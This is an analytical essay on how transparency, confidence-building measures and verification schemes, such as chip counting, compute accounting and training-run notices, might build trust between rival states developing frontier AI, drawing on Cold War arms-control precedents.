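# Transparency and Accountability for AI Research as Means of Building Trust Between States

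## Why AI powers mistrust each other, and what openness and accountability mean

Several governments, above all those of the United States and China, treat artificial intelligence as a source of economic and military power, and each sees only part of what the others are developing. Some people propose that states reduce the resulting mistrust by sharing more information about their AI research, such as how much computing power they have or what their best models can do. A related proposal is to hold governments and companies accountable for misuse of the technology. Both proposals mainly concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

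The United States and China mistrust each other over AI. According to a commentary in China-US Focus, the United States increasingly sees Chinese AI development as a strategic challenge, while China sees American rules and alliances on AI as a way to contain China. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reported that each country sees the other as the problem.

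### The security dilemma

Some of this mistrust would arise even between states with no hostile plans. The classic account is *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978), which argues that many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. Britain, for example, needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open. A navy that large could also raid coasts, cut off trade and isolate colonies, so Germany had reason to fear it whatever the British intended.

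If a state builds a very large data centre for training and running AI, a rival cannot tell from above whether it serves medical research, ordinary commerce, or a team that looks for ways into foreign computer networks. The operators could also switch between these uses without changing the chips. The rival has to guess, and if it guesses cautiously, it builds a data centre of its own, whose purpose the first state cannot determine either. Both governments are then more worried than before, even though neither has lied.

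Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, observe that almost all technology is dual-use to some degree, with both civilian and military applications. General-purpose AI models still pose a particular problem because their breadth makes it easy to adapt a civilian model for military work, as Hickey (2024) points out in *The GPT Dilemma*. This makes it hard for one state to discern another's purpose in building such a model.

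The dilemma is worse when a state has more to lose by misjudging its rival. Jervis thought that the fear of being exploited drives it more than anything else, since a state that can survive being cheated can wait and see. In an invented example, two states each value mutual restraint at 4, racing while the other holds back at 3, a race between both at 2, and holding back while the other races at 1. A state then does better to hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do so is above 50%. If being left behind is instead a disaster, valued at −5, the state must be more than 87.5% sure of its rival's restraint before holding back is the better choice, even though neither side has become greedier.

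AI may resemble the disaster case, because some analysts expect AI systems to speed up the development of their successors so much that a small lead becomes decisive. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that others doubt this, because espionage or countermeasures might soon wipe out the advantage. The possibility of a decisive lead can frighten a government even while the question is unsettled.

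### Capabilities and intentions

A state can be unsure of its rival's capabilities or intentions, and information affects these two uncertainties very differently.

Uncertainty about capabilities can cause conflict by itself. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* illustrates this with two states that dispute $100 and would each lose $20 by fighting. If each is certain of victory, each expects $80 from war, and no division of $100 gives both of them $80. At least one must be mistaken, and with better information they would see a division that both prefer to fighting. Analysts can count planes and missiles, but Rendall and colleagues write that AI is hard to count and that the tests people use to assess it are imprecise and often measure the wrong things, so two governments could look at the same models and disagree about who is ahead.

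Fearon uses the war of 1904 between Russia and Japan to illustrate two obstacles that keep states from simply telling each other what they know, and both also arise with AI. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win. The Japanese chief of staff, who had much better intelligence and a more accurate picture of Japan's reformed army, put the chances at fifty-fifty. Japan would probably have preferred a compromise, and the Russians might have offered one had they known what the Japanese knew. But the Russians had no reason to believe a Japanese announcement about the quality of Japanese troops, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made winning less likely.

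A state can in principle show others its present capabilities, but its intentions are harder to show because the ones that matter most concern the future. As Jervis noted, leaders cannot bind their successors. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) adds two difficulties that powerful AI makes worse. A state's behavior while others can still punish it is weak evidence of how it would behave once AI had made it far stronger. Its aims may also change, because new people take office or because dominance starts to look achievable.

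Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, finds the same problem in American judgements of China in the early 2000s. China was cooperating with US-led institutions, but a China with hostile aims would have done so too, to avoid opposition while its economy grew. Observers could therefore infer little about its aims from the cooperation.

A state can sometimes show its intentions by giving up certain capabilities, for instance by buying only defensive weapons. Yoder points out that this works only if observers can tell defensive equipment from offensive, and they cannot do that with a hall full of AI chips. Disclosure can therefore reveal most about a state's present capabilities, less about its present intentions, and very little about what its government will want in ten years.

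### Cheap talk and costly signals

A statement is cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it, whether it is true or false. The state with the new data centre might announce that the centre is for medical research. A state planning cyberattacks would make the same claim just as readily, so other states learn nothing about the centre's purpose from it.

Fearon argues for the general point by supposing that state A would demand less whenever state B declared that it would fight. B would then declare this whether or not it meant to fight. A can foresee this, so it learns nothing from the declaration and makes the same demand as before.

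Suppose a rival thinks the builder of the data centre is equally likely to be benign or hostile. Both kinds of builder would make the announcement, so it should not change the rival's estimate. But if the rival sees the builder take a step that a benign builder would always take and a hostile one would take only one time in four, it should raise its estimate that the builder is benign from 50% to 80%.

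A step of that sort is a costly signal, which works because taking it would harm a dishonest state. Yoder stresses that it need not harm an honest one. In practice, though, the known ways of reassuring a rival tend to harm honest states too. A state that cuts its forces to calm one neighbour is also weaker against all the others. Public promises are of limited help, because voters who punish a leader for backing down from a threat may not mind when the leader breaks a promise to an adversary. Yoder concludes that it is harder to convince a rival of good intentions than of a willingness to fight, though not impossible.

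CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has matched four kinds of costly signal to AI:

- Tying hands: a government publicly commits itself to testing its models, and its reputation suffers if it does not.
- Sunk costs: it pays at the outset, for example for testing facilities or a licensing system.
- Installment costs: it accepts a continuing burden, such as keeping account of the chips in its data centres.
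- Reducible costs: it pays up front for something that later conduct can earn back, such as AI models whose workings people can interpret.

Patell and Guest doubt that several of these signals work when the prize is world dominance. An aggressive state gains even more than a peaceful one from lulling its rivals, so it will also be willing to bear sunk or installment costs. They see more promise in costs that fall only on a state that breaks its word, such as forfeited assets, but concede that no realistic sum may be large enough. They conclude, however, that a rival unsure whether AI can deliver dominance may need only modest reassurance to refrain from drastic action.

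But talk is sometimes informative. In Trager's (2010) model, from *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, a threatened state can do more than back down or fight, and even diplomatic statements that are easy to make affect what states believe about each other's intentions. Fearon also accepts that talk can be informative between states that deal with each other often enough to build a reputation.

### What a state could disclose

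The kinds of information a state might release about AI research differ in how much they would settle a worried rival's doubts and how much they would help a rival copy the research. The grades below are rough judgements of each, and more detail usually raises both.

| Information | Use to a worried rival | Use to a copying rival |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power: number and type of chips, location, electricity supply | High. It limits what a state can train and run. | Low. A count teaches nobody to make chips, though locations could help a saboteur. |
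| Training runs: start, scale, purpose | High for start and scale, which give early warning. Low for purpose, which is only a statement. | Medium. Scale hints at which investments pay off. |
| Internal capabilities: what unreleased models can do | Very high. This is what the rival fears. | Medium. Knowing that something is possible shows a competitor where to aim. |
| Safety tests: which dangers developers check for, and the results | Medium. They show care, but a developer can choose flattering tests. | Low for summaries, higher for the test materials. |
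| Incidents: failures and misuse | High in a crisis, when an accident can look like an attack. | Low, unless the report describes a flaw that nobody has yet fixed. |
| Methods: algorithms, training data, code | Low. They show how a model works and little about its purpose. | Very high. |

Computing power is relatively easy to check, largely because chips are physical objects. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge it easier to place checkable controls on chips than on data or algorithms. But an accurate count of the declared chips does not prove that no others exist. Patell and Guest note that a rival would have to believe that the AI systems it knows about are harmless and that no secret ones exist, and that ruling out secret ones might mean tracking large amounts of computing power across a whole country.

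Internal capabilities are hard to be open about because they are what a rival most wants to know, and the access it would need to check them could expose secrets that the developer must protect. Incidents are easier to be open about, which may be why Washington and Beijing could discuss an alert system in September 2026, as Lim and Kok (2026) reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. Even talking about safety reveals information. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, quotes former American officials who value safety talks because Washington can learn about Chinese advances and vulnerabilities from them, which could give an official in Beijing a reason to say less.

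### Transparency, verification and accountability

Transparency means giving another state or the public information about one's AI research, whether or not anyone can check it. For example, a government might publish a list of its data centres. Such a list is a declaration, the government's own statement of what it has.

Verification means that another party, or a body it accepts, checks whether statements are true or conduct is as claimed. A state can do some of this alone, with satellites and spies. Harack and colleagues think such methods can show the broad shape of a rival's chip and power infrastructure but cannot reliably show what the chips are computing. Verifying that requires the rival to cooperate and actively demonstrate that it is keeping to the agreement.

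Accountability means that an identified actor, such as a government or company, must answer for its conduct and face consequences if it breaks a rule or causes harm. In *Trust by Design?*, a policy brief on military AI, Marijan (2025) argues that trust between states should rest on clear claims, evidence and accountability together.

Openness and accountability depend on each other. Suppose a government declares that a data centre holds 100,000 chips and is used for medical research. The declaration gives inspectors something definite to check, and without inspections it is cheap talk. If inspectors find twice as many chips and nobody is punished, the government has lost little by lying and may lie again. A penalty for false declarations would make the declaration a costly signal, because the government would be harmed if it were caught lying. Penalties require evidence of who did what, so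 accountability needs both disclosure and checking.

Many proposals would require much less than this. A confidence-building measure is a limited step meant to stop rivals from misreading each other, such as a hotline or advance notice of a military exercise. It need not limit their weapons or research. Puscas (2022), in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, describes such steps as voluntary and flexible, which makes them easier to accept. Puscas also lists common problems: states carry them out selectively, use them to deceive, or drop them after a change in domestic politics.

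### Companies hold much of the information

A government can disclose only what it knows, and private companies do most frontier AI research. CSET warns that these companies' interests may diverge from those of the state where they are based. A company's engineers may be the only people who know what its unreleased models can do, so a minister might truthfully deny knowing about a dangerous model running in the country.

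A rival may well not believe the denial. Patell and Guest cite how Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players at the board game Go. The researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. The American government has given them some grounds for this by awarding Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts for military uses of AI. Other countries may therefore hold a state responsible for research that it neither ordered nor understands.

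### Where the main views part

Some writers propose starting with small exchanges and building on them. Marijan compares this with the modest beginnings of arms control between the United States and the Soviet Union. Tsinghua CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, also expects limited steps to help experts get to know one another and gradually reduce mistrust, even if the wider political dispute continues.

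Others want verification first, since a hostile state could make the same small disclosures as a friendly one. An essay in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, lists the questions to answer before relying on an agreement: what inspectors must observe, who must reveal it, what other information would leak in the process, and whether cheating would be detected in time to respond.

The remaining view is that a state should keep its research closed and rely on its own strength. Its defenders can cite Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that states cannot trust rivals not to use superintelligent AI against them, though Patell and Guest dispute this. If the claim is right, knowing that a rival is behaving well now is of little use, and giving the rival information may do harm.

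The disagreement is partly about facts. Advocates of small steps have to show that a disclosure minor enough to be safe can still change a rival's mind. Those who would verify first need methods that reveal cheating without revealing much else, and need them before the technology has changed. Advocates of strength have to show that secrecy preserves a lead, rather than mainly making the other side assume the worst and race harder. Those who want governments to answer for misuse have to explain how governments would control companies that know more about the technology than they do.

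## The case that sharing information builds trust step by step

Advocates of confidence-building measures want to prevent specific errors, such as a government mistaking a military exercise for an invasion. They do not expect one disclosure to reveal whether a rival is hostile. Even enemies can agree to prevent such errors, because neither gains from an accidental war. *AI and International Stability* (2021), by Horowitz and Scharre for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, bases its proposals for military AI on this shared interest.

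Advocates also expect small exchanges to lead to larger ones. Officials who regularly send each other notices learn whom to call and what a normal notice looks like, and each notice that proves true is a little evidence that the next one will be. The measures are voluntary, but when a government maintains one for years, other states come to expect it to continue. In a 2024 report for UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, Puscas notes that other states have reacted sternly when a government abruptly dropped a long-standing practice. Because a government risks that reaction if it stops, its commitment to the practice becomes somewhat more credible.

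Confidence-building measures are also easy to start. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023) point out in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence: Workshop Proceedings* that they can involve fewer negotiators than a treaty, put less of a government's credibility at risk, and are easier to change as the technology changes. They are also easier to abandon. Ashford (2021) argues in *Build cooperation cycles not security spirals* that Washington has neglected reassurance. American officials mostly talk about reassuring allies, and have tried to deter China and Russia by building up forces.

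### How the Cold War measures worked

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a direct line between their leaders in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis. It carried written messages by telegraph, and both governments used it during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. After an attack on the American ship *Liberty* in 1967, Washington used the line to tell Moscow that the carrier aircraft in the air were flying to the ship. Soviet commanders might otherwise have thought the United States was joining the war.

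The 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement covered the U.S. and Soviet navies, which often operated at close range. The encyclopedia entry *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* lists its main rules, which set procedures for ships and aircraft near each other and banned simulated attacks, such as aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships. A 1973 protocol extended the ban to non-military ships. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the agreement did not limit the size or weapons of either fleet.

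Naval officers ran the agreement, and the Hampton Roads Naval Museum (2018) considers this one reason for its success. The two sides met every year and kept the details private so that they could speak freely.

The number of incidents fell substantially in the agreement's first decade, according to the Naval Historical Foundation's *Trust Began with a Lie* (2016). Much of that decade was a period of détente, so better relations may explain part of the fall. An episode in September 1983 is more persuasive, even though the account comes from American admirals, because the Soviet Navy changed its conduct during a crisis, when relations were very bad. After Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner, the Soviet Navy interfered with American and Japanese recovery operations. The United States protested through the agreement's procedure, and the harassment stopped.

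The Wilson Center's *Beyond Competition* is more sceptical. It argues from American records of the negotiations that both governments cared more about their own strategic and tactical aims, and that the agreement did not ease tension between them. This need not weaken the advocates' case much, since rules can prevent collisions even between hostile navies. But incidents continued. The Naval Historical Foundation's *Incidents at Sea*, a review of a history that runs to 2016, reports more than 300 since 1972 between the US Navy and the Soviet, Russian or Chinese navies, or about seven a year.

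The United States and China signed a maritime agreement in 1998 that adopted many provisions of the 1972 US-Soviet agreement but, according to the U.S. Naval Institute, left out its signalling system. Incidents continued after 1998, and after a further memorandum in 2014. It is hard to know whether the missing signals mattered or whether the two governments were less interested in making the rules work.

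On land, the measures grew over time. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, 35 states agreed to exchange information about major military activities, announce them in advance and invite observers, all voluntarily. The threshold for announcing a manoeuvre was 25,000 troops. The Stockholm Document of 1986 made the measures verifiable, and the Vienna Document of 1990 provided for on-site inspections and a yearly exchange of military information. The 1999 version also limited how often a state could hold exercises with more than 40,000 troops.

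Europe went from voluntary notices to inspections in 15 years, which is the advocates' best example of small steps leading to larger ones. But Soviet policy changed under Mikhail Gorbachev in the same period, so governments may have accepted inspections because relations were improving for other reasons.

The Vienna Document did not prevent Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In February 2022, with Russian troops massed near the border, Ukraine used the document's procedure for unusual military activities to ask Russia for an explanation. Russia did not answer, and invaded later that month. Its silence was some evidence of its plans, since a government with an innocent explanation would have had good reason to give it. The contacts created by earlier agreements also proved fragile. In 2012, American and Russian delegations toasted the 40th anniversary of the Incidents at Sea agreement together.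 The Naval Historical Foundation's *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary INCSEA Celebrations* (2022) anticipated no such celebration for the 50th.

### Adapting the measures to AI

Horowitz, Kahn and Mahoney proposed measures of this kind for military AI in *The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). In 2021 Horowitz and Kahn described several ways AI could cause a conflict nobody wanted: a system might malfunction, people might use a working system badly and worsen a crisis, or uncertainty about how algorithms will behave might stop governments from signalling clearly. They also argued that measures could start small and grow into formal rules. In a separate article, they argued that the United States could reduce the risk of accidental conflict while still pursuing military leadership, which is a reply to any American critics who fear that cooperation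 means giving up a lead.

CNAS suggests a version of the 1972 agreement for drones and other autonomous systems. Outsiders can see whether a drone keeps its distance, even though they cannot inspect its program. In 2020, Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese army, also cited the agreement when he recommended US-China measures that would cover military AI. Research is harder to cover this way because a model in training does nothing that a foreign ship or aircraft could observe.

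The 2023 workshop, which OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley hosted, dealt more directly with general-purpose models. Its participants came from AI companies, government, universities and civil society, and they settled on six measures:

| Measure | What it is meant to do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis hotlines | Clarify whether a person or a machine caused a military move | The other side may not answer |
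| Incident sharing | Warn others about failures and unexpected behaviour | Nobody has settled what counts as an incident |
| Model, transparency and system cards | Describe a model's uses, limits and test results | Outsiders struggle to check them |
| Content provenance and watermarks | Expose fabricated videos or orders | People can remove or forge the marks |
| Joint red-teaming and table-top exercises | Search for dangerous abilities together and rehearse emergencies | Hard to organise when trust is low |
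| Sharing datasets and evaluations | Help developers train and test models to refuse dangerous requests | Arms-control law restricts some data, and refusals cover only known dangers |

Hotlines had failed only months earlier, in February 2023, when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States and the Chinese military refused a call from the American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin. Shoker and colleagues report that some researchers thought the Chinese military saw such measures as a disadvantage and as a way to make bold American behaviour seem normal. Another thought that Chinese officers avoid bringing bad news to their superiors.

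A developer can publish a system card without giving anyone access to the model, which protects its secrets but leaves rivals unable to confirm the results. Shoker and colleagues accept that adversaries may exaggerate or understate what their models can do, and recommend supplementing the cards with joint testing. Miotto (2025), in *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, doubts that rival states will publish such cards for military systems, since doing so would reveal their weaknesses.

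Miotto therefore prefers to leave the software alone and ask what the military equipment is for. If a state sends an AI-guided drone to patrol its border, the neighbours may care more about why it is there than about how well its software works. Several provisions of the Vienna Document could help:

- In their existing exchanges on defence planning, states could include budgets, research and development, and new doctrines that involve AI.
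- If an AI-guided drone strayed across a border, a designated contact could quickly explain that it had malfunctioned.
- States could record such incidents on the network that they already use to exchange military information.
- A state that introduced a new AI-equipped vehicle could demonstrate it to the others without revealing its algorithm or training data.

Miotto expects no formal update of the Vienna Document soon, because of the war in Ukraine, and suggests that states use its provisions voluntarily instead. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe set a precedent by adopting 16 voluntary measures on cybersecurity between 2013 and 2016. The larger gap is that the Vienna Document concerns armed forces, so a company's new general-purpose model would not appear in these exchanges unless a military bought it or paid for the research.

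Romansky (2025), in *Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures Around Artificial Intelligence*, separates measures about capabilities, such as data exchanges, from measures about behaviour, such as hotlines. AI needs both, because even a developer that is open about a system's purpose may not foresee what the system will do. Romansky also recommends borrowing from the EU's 2024 AI Act by concentrating on specific risks, bringing companies and other non-state groups into the talks, and creating an oversight body that gathers information. However, no authority can impose rules on the United States and China the way the EU could impose its act on companies in its market.

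### What states said they would accept

UNIDIR asked governments about such ideas at a closed workshop in late May 2024. Delegates from all the UN's regional groups scored 16 options from 1 (none) to 4 (high) on acceptability, meaning political feasibility, and on impact, meaning how much good the option would probably do. Puscas gives average scores but not the number of respondents, and calls the results illustrative.

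| Option | Acceptability | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Commit to writing a national AI strategy | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| Share best practices on national strategies | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| Convene experts on misuse and proliferation | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| Hold unofficial exchanges between scientists and scholars | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Publish best practices for testing AI | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Hold military talks on scenarios that could escalate | 3.4 | 3.5 |
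| Hold military talks on uses other than weapons | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| Fund training in legal reviews of AI weapons | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| Strengthen domestic controls against proliferation | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Support civilian AI safety research at home | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| Agree on principles for the riskiest uses | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Hold expert talks on safety terms and standards | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Publish how the state reviews the legality of AI weapons | 3.0 | 3.3 |
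| Agree on a code of conduct for autonomous weapons | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Create a new international mechanism for AI safety exchanges | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| Create a UN expert group on these measures | 2.5 | 2.7 |

The delegates liked most of the list, and only the two proposals for new bodies scored below 3 on acceptability. Some delegates worried about duplicating existing work, which is a burden for small delegations. Without knowing the number of respondents, we can't read much into a gap of 0.1, since one or two delegates could account for it.

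For openness about research, the scores matter less than the fact that no option involved revealing a government's computing power, training runs or unreleased models. The closest comparison concerns legal reviews, where delegates rated paying to train reviewers (3.3) above publishing their own methods (3.0). Puscas suggests that states may be less willing to share information about their own procedures. If so, they would probably be even less willing to disclose their best models.

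### Doing safety research together

Rivals can also be open by working on the same safety problems. CNAS compares this with the Apollo–Soyuz mission of 1975, when American and Soviet spacecraft docked in orbit to promote cooperation between civilian scientists. Researchers from several countries, including the United States and China, have drawn up the Singapore Consensus, a list of shared priorities for AI safety research first published in 2025. That year the UN General Assembly also created a scientific panel on AI, whose 40 members serve in a personal capacity and assess existing research.

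Shared tests could directly reduce disagreement about who is ahead by giving two governments at least one result that both accept. But the UN panel cannot make a company hand over unpublished results, and a list of research priorities does not require anyone to reveal a model. The panel and the list do more to build a common understanding of the dangers than to show one government what another has.

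People disagree about whether safety research can be shared without helping a rival's military. Shoker and colleagues treat safety and performance as separate fields, and point out that companies already publish some safety work while keeping other research to themselves. CNAS is more cautious, because better testing would also make an adversary's weapons more reliable. A government has to decide whether a rival's AI is more dangerous when it works well or when it fails unpredictably. Unpredictable failure seems fairly clearly worse in an early-warning system that might mistake a flock of birds for missiles, but the answer is much less clear for a system that finds targets.

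The UNIDIR delegates rated domestic support for civilian safety research 2.8 for impact, the second-lowest score on the list. They rated exchanges between scientists higher, at 3.2, perhaps because researchers in other countries learn little from work they take no part in.

### An example: announcing a large training run

No agreement yet requires governments to warn each other before a large training run, but the Vienna Document's notices offer a model. A UN expert group on outer space proposed in 2013 that states designing such a measure should settle who carries it out, what they do, why, when and how, and how others can confirm it. A notice about a training run might contain:

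- **Sender:** the government, using information from the developer, with a contact who answers day and night.
- **Timing:** six weeks before the start, with an update if the plan changes.
- **Scale:** the data centre's location, the number of chips, the expected duration and the electricity needed.
- **Purpose:** for instance, a general-purpose commercial model.
- **Confirmation:** the rival compares the date and power use with its own satellite images.

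The notice would leave out algorithms, training data and code.

Suppose two states are two weeks into a naval crisis when one sees a new data centre on the other's territory go from nearly idle to full power. Its analysts fear an emergency project to build cyberweapons. Before the surge, they had put the chance of such a project at 10%, and the project would certainly cause a surge in power. There was also a 20% chance that a company would start an ordinary training run there that month. With no further information, the surge should raise their estimate from 10% to about 36%.

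Now suppose that the other government had announced six weeks earlier that a run would take place on that date. The notice could not have been a response to the crisis, and the analysts would have expected the surge whether or not there was an emergency project, so their estimate should stay at 10%. The notice keeps them from mistaking a routine commercial event for a reaction to the crisis, even if nobody believes the stated purpose.

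The same system would make an unannounced surge more alarming. If companies fail to announce one ordinary run in ten, a surge without a notice should raise the analysts' estimated probability of an emergency project to more than 80%. That warning is useful if the project exists but dangerous if an official forgot to send a form. Such slips are fairly likely, since poor coordination between agencies can also cause errors in declarations under the Biological Weapons Convention, so the contact person would matter as much as the notice.

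A government could still defeat the system by planning a hostile project months ahead and announcing it as commercial. It could also train a model openly and adapt it for military use later.

### Rivals with no wish for restraint

Critics object that measures like these work only between states that already want to exercise restraint. Some of the advocates' own remarks support this objection. Miotto makes the development of new measures conditional on rebuilding trust, even though the measures are supposed to create trust. CNAS concedes that military talks are hardest to hold when both sides lack trust and most need to talk.

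The Cold War record answers part of this objection by showing that a shared fear of accidents can take the place of goodwill. The United States and the Soviet Union kept building weapons to use against each other, but both feared an accidental war. That fear was enough for them to agree to install a hotline in 1963 and to stop their ships from staging mock attacks in 1972. In 1983, when neither government trusted the other, the Soviet Navy still gave way to an American protest.

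But fear of accidents supports only some rules. CNAS thinks the best rules are those a state would harm itself by breaking, much as a driver gains nothing by driving on the wrong side of the road. It contrasts them with the old rules for capturing merchant ships, which submarines in the First World War could not follow without surfacing and exposing themselves to attack. Ignoring those rules gave too great an advantage, and unrestricted submarine warfare followed.

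Even a selfish government has reason to announce an ordinary training run, because doing so has little downside and spares it a false alarm. But a government that believed it was close to a decisive lead would have a strong reason to conceal the run that might secure it, even if it announced all the others. The 1972 agreement had a similar exception. The United States insisted that it contain no rules for encounters between submarines, the vessels whose usefulness depended most on staying hidden.

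## The case that trust must rest on verification

Voluntary notices are least useful when a government has a lot to hide. Advocates of verification therefore want agreements that a state can rely on even if it expects its rival to cheat whenever cheating is to the rival's advantage. Harack and colleagues compare the problem to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties would both gain from mutual restraint, but each does better by cheating, whatever the other does. If each side can detect a violation early enough to respond, cheating may no longer be in either side's interest.

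*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues that extreme shared risks can lead even rival powers to cooperate, as they did in nuclear arms control. Even then, a state may refuse to limit its own AI if it cannot tell whether others are doing the same. But verification cannot make a state want to cooperate. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out that a state that expected its lead to give it a lasting monopoly would have no incentive to accept monitoring.

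Daley's fairly modest test case would require the United States and China to declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation, but neither would have to stop training. It would make the advance notice compulsory and add checks to find undeclared runs.

### Checking one declaration

Suppose a government declares that a data centre holds 100,000 AI chips, and that the chips were not used last month for training above the agreed limit. Baker and colleagues split the task of checking such a claim into two parts. Inspectors have to confirm that the declared work is what the operator claims, and that there is no undeclared work, either in this data centre or in a hidden one.

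*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a low-tech method in which inspectors visit the site, count the chips and install cameras so that nobody can secretly move them. States could do this immediately if they let the inspectors in. In a high-tech version, each chip would report its location by answering signals from servers around the world. A signal cannot travel faster than light, so a quick answer shows that the chip is near the server. But the chip has to prove its identity with a secret digital key, and anyone who extracted the key could fake the location.

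To deal with undeclared chips, Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips through the supply chain than search for secret data centres, because the industry that makes advanced chips is small enough to monitor. Tracking requires a complete count of chips at the start and a way to stop smuggling.

Inspectors also need to know what the chips did. The operator could keep a register of all the work the chips do, which Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. In a 30-day month, 100,000 chips provide 72 million chip-hours. If a forbidden training run would take 10 million, the operator has to account for more than 62 million, or about 86%, to show that too few were left for one. Even that may not be enough, because a developer can split one training run across several data centres. Three sites that each left 9 million chip-hours unexplained could together hide a run of 27 million.

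An operator could also write false entries in the register. To detect them, inspectors could re-run a random sample of the recorded work on computers that both sides trust, and compare the results. If 5% of the entries were false, re-running 60 would catch at least one false entry about 95% of the time. If only 1% were false, inspectors would need to re-run about 300 for the same chance.

These figures rest on the assumption that a false entry always fails the test. A cheater might design code and data to pass such partial re-runs, and Baker and colleagues list detecting this as an open problem. An honest operator could also fail, because the same model can give slightly different outputs when run twice on the same input.

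Inspectors might learn enough without seeing the work itself. Power meters, or devices that read the traffic between chips, could help them distinguish training from inference, the everyday use of a finished model. Scher and Thiergart think power use alone is a poor guide when a well-resourced state is trying to disguise what its chips are doing. They think restricting the connections between groups of chips is more promising. During training, chips constantly exchange large amounts of data about how to adjust the model, whereas a chatbot mostly needs to receive and send text. A group of 128 chips with fast connections to each other and a very slow connection to the outside could run a chatbot but could not efficiently join a large training run.

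A secret project also needs staff, who might talk. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes ready to use and interviews relatively simple, but they are unsure how well either would work, since this depends on how many people know about the violation, how loyal they are and how well they lie. Scher and Thiergart expect both methods to be effective. Baker and colleagues' doubts seem reasonable for a military project with a small, carefully chosen staff, but less so for a commercial laboratory whose engineers often change jobs.

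Finally, states can monitor each other without an agreement, using spies and national technical means (their own satellites, sensors and other intelligence tools). But a government that uses secret intelligence to accuse its rival may struggle to convince anyone else, especially if it cannot reveal its sources.

### Which checks are ready

Baker and colleagues sort the main methods into six layers. They think each layer could verify compliance by itself if states fully developed it, so a cheater would have to defeat all six.

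| Layer | How it would work | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep protected records of their own work | Some versions are common, but states would need much more secure ones |
| Network taps | Devices read the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Engineers could add some to existing chips; the strongest need new hardware |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar devices show whether the declared work adds up to the total | Technical problems remain, and the analysis needs computers that both sides trust |
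| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Ready, with uncertain results |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for contradictions between staff members' accounts | Relatively simple, with uncertain results |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, intercepted messages and hacking | Already in use, with uncertain results |

The three layers that rely on people could provide some assurance with little preparation. The three that rely on equipment could eventually be more precise, but Baker and colleagues expect cheaters to evade them until researchers make substantial progress.

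Scher and Thiergart similarly judge that most of the methods they survey need years of research. One exception is a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip, compares the chip's memory with the declared work and can destroy the chip if someone tampers with it. They estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips. They also think states could verify many agreements very soon if they had to, because access can often replace technology. For instance, if a chip cannot reliably report its location, an inspector can go and look at it.

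Harack and colleagues ask which agreements states could verify, both today and after five years of serious effort. States could already verify a project in which they pool resources for a shared goal. They could not yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but probably could after five years. Whether they could verify a system for detecting AI emergencies is a "maybe" even then. Harack and colleagues are least hopeful about detailed rules for AI-enabled weapons, because states would have to open up some of their most sensitive equipment.

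Their optimism about data centres is somewhat credible because they assume difficult conditions: developers can spread training across many small sites, better algorithms rapidly increase what a given number of chips can do, and armies and spy agencies use AI for secret work that an agreement must still cover. But the five-year timeline depends on a serious effort from governments.

### Why access can prevent an agreement

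Replacing technology with access creates another problem, the transparency-security trade-off. Daley recounts how the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman use it to explain why arms control is so rare. An agreement has to give each state enough access to tell whether the other is complying, but the same access can reveal weaknesses that the observer could exploit in a later crisis or war. States can agree only if some level of access would expose cheating without giving the observer an advantage, and often no such level exists.

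The trade-off is mild when a state can see the forbidden object from outside. Missile silos are large, fixed and easy to recognise, so satellites can count them. The trade-off is much worse for biological weapons, because a fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or a biological agent, and an inspector has to enter the plant to find out which. Daley places AI data centres between these cases. The buildings and their power supplies are visible, but the same chips may serve customers, intelligence analysts and the armed forces. An inspector who checks a training run might also learn how quickly the state can assemble computing power, where its bottlenecks are and how a leading laboratory organises its work.

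An agreement can fail even though both states want it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the host of a data centre would gain 10 from a working agreement, compared with an unrestricted race. Compared with complying, a secret training run would gain it 30 if nobody noticed and lose it 20 if inspectors caught it. Cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of detection exceeds 60%, where the expected loss (0.6 × 20) equals the expected gain (0.4 × 30).

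| Access | Chance of detecting a secret run | Cost to the host of what the rival learns |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites only | 10% | 0 |
| Counting chips | 30% | 3 |
| Power and network records | 50% | 8 |
| Re-running samples of work | 70% | 15 |
| Full access to code and staff | 90% | 25 |

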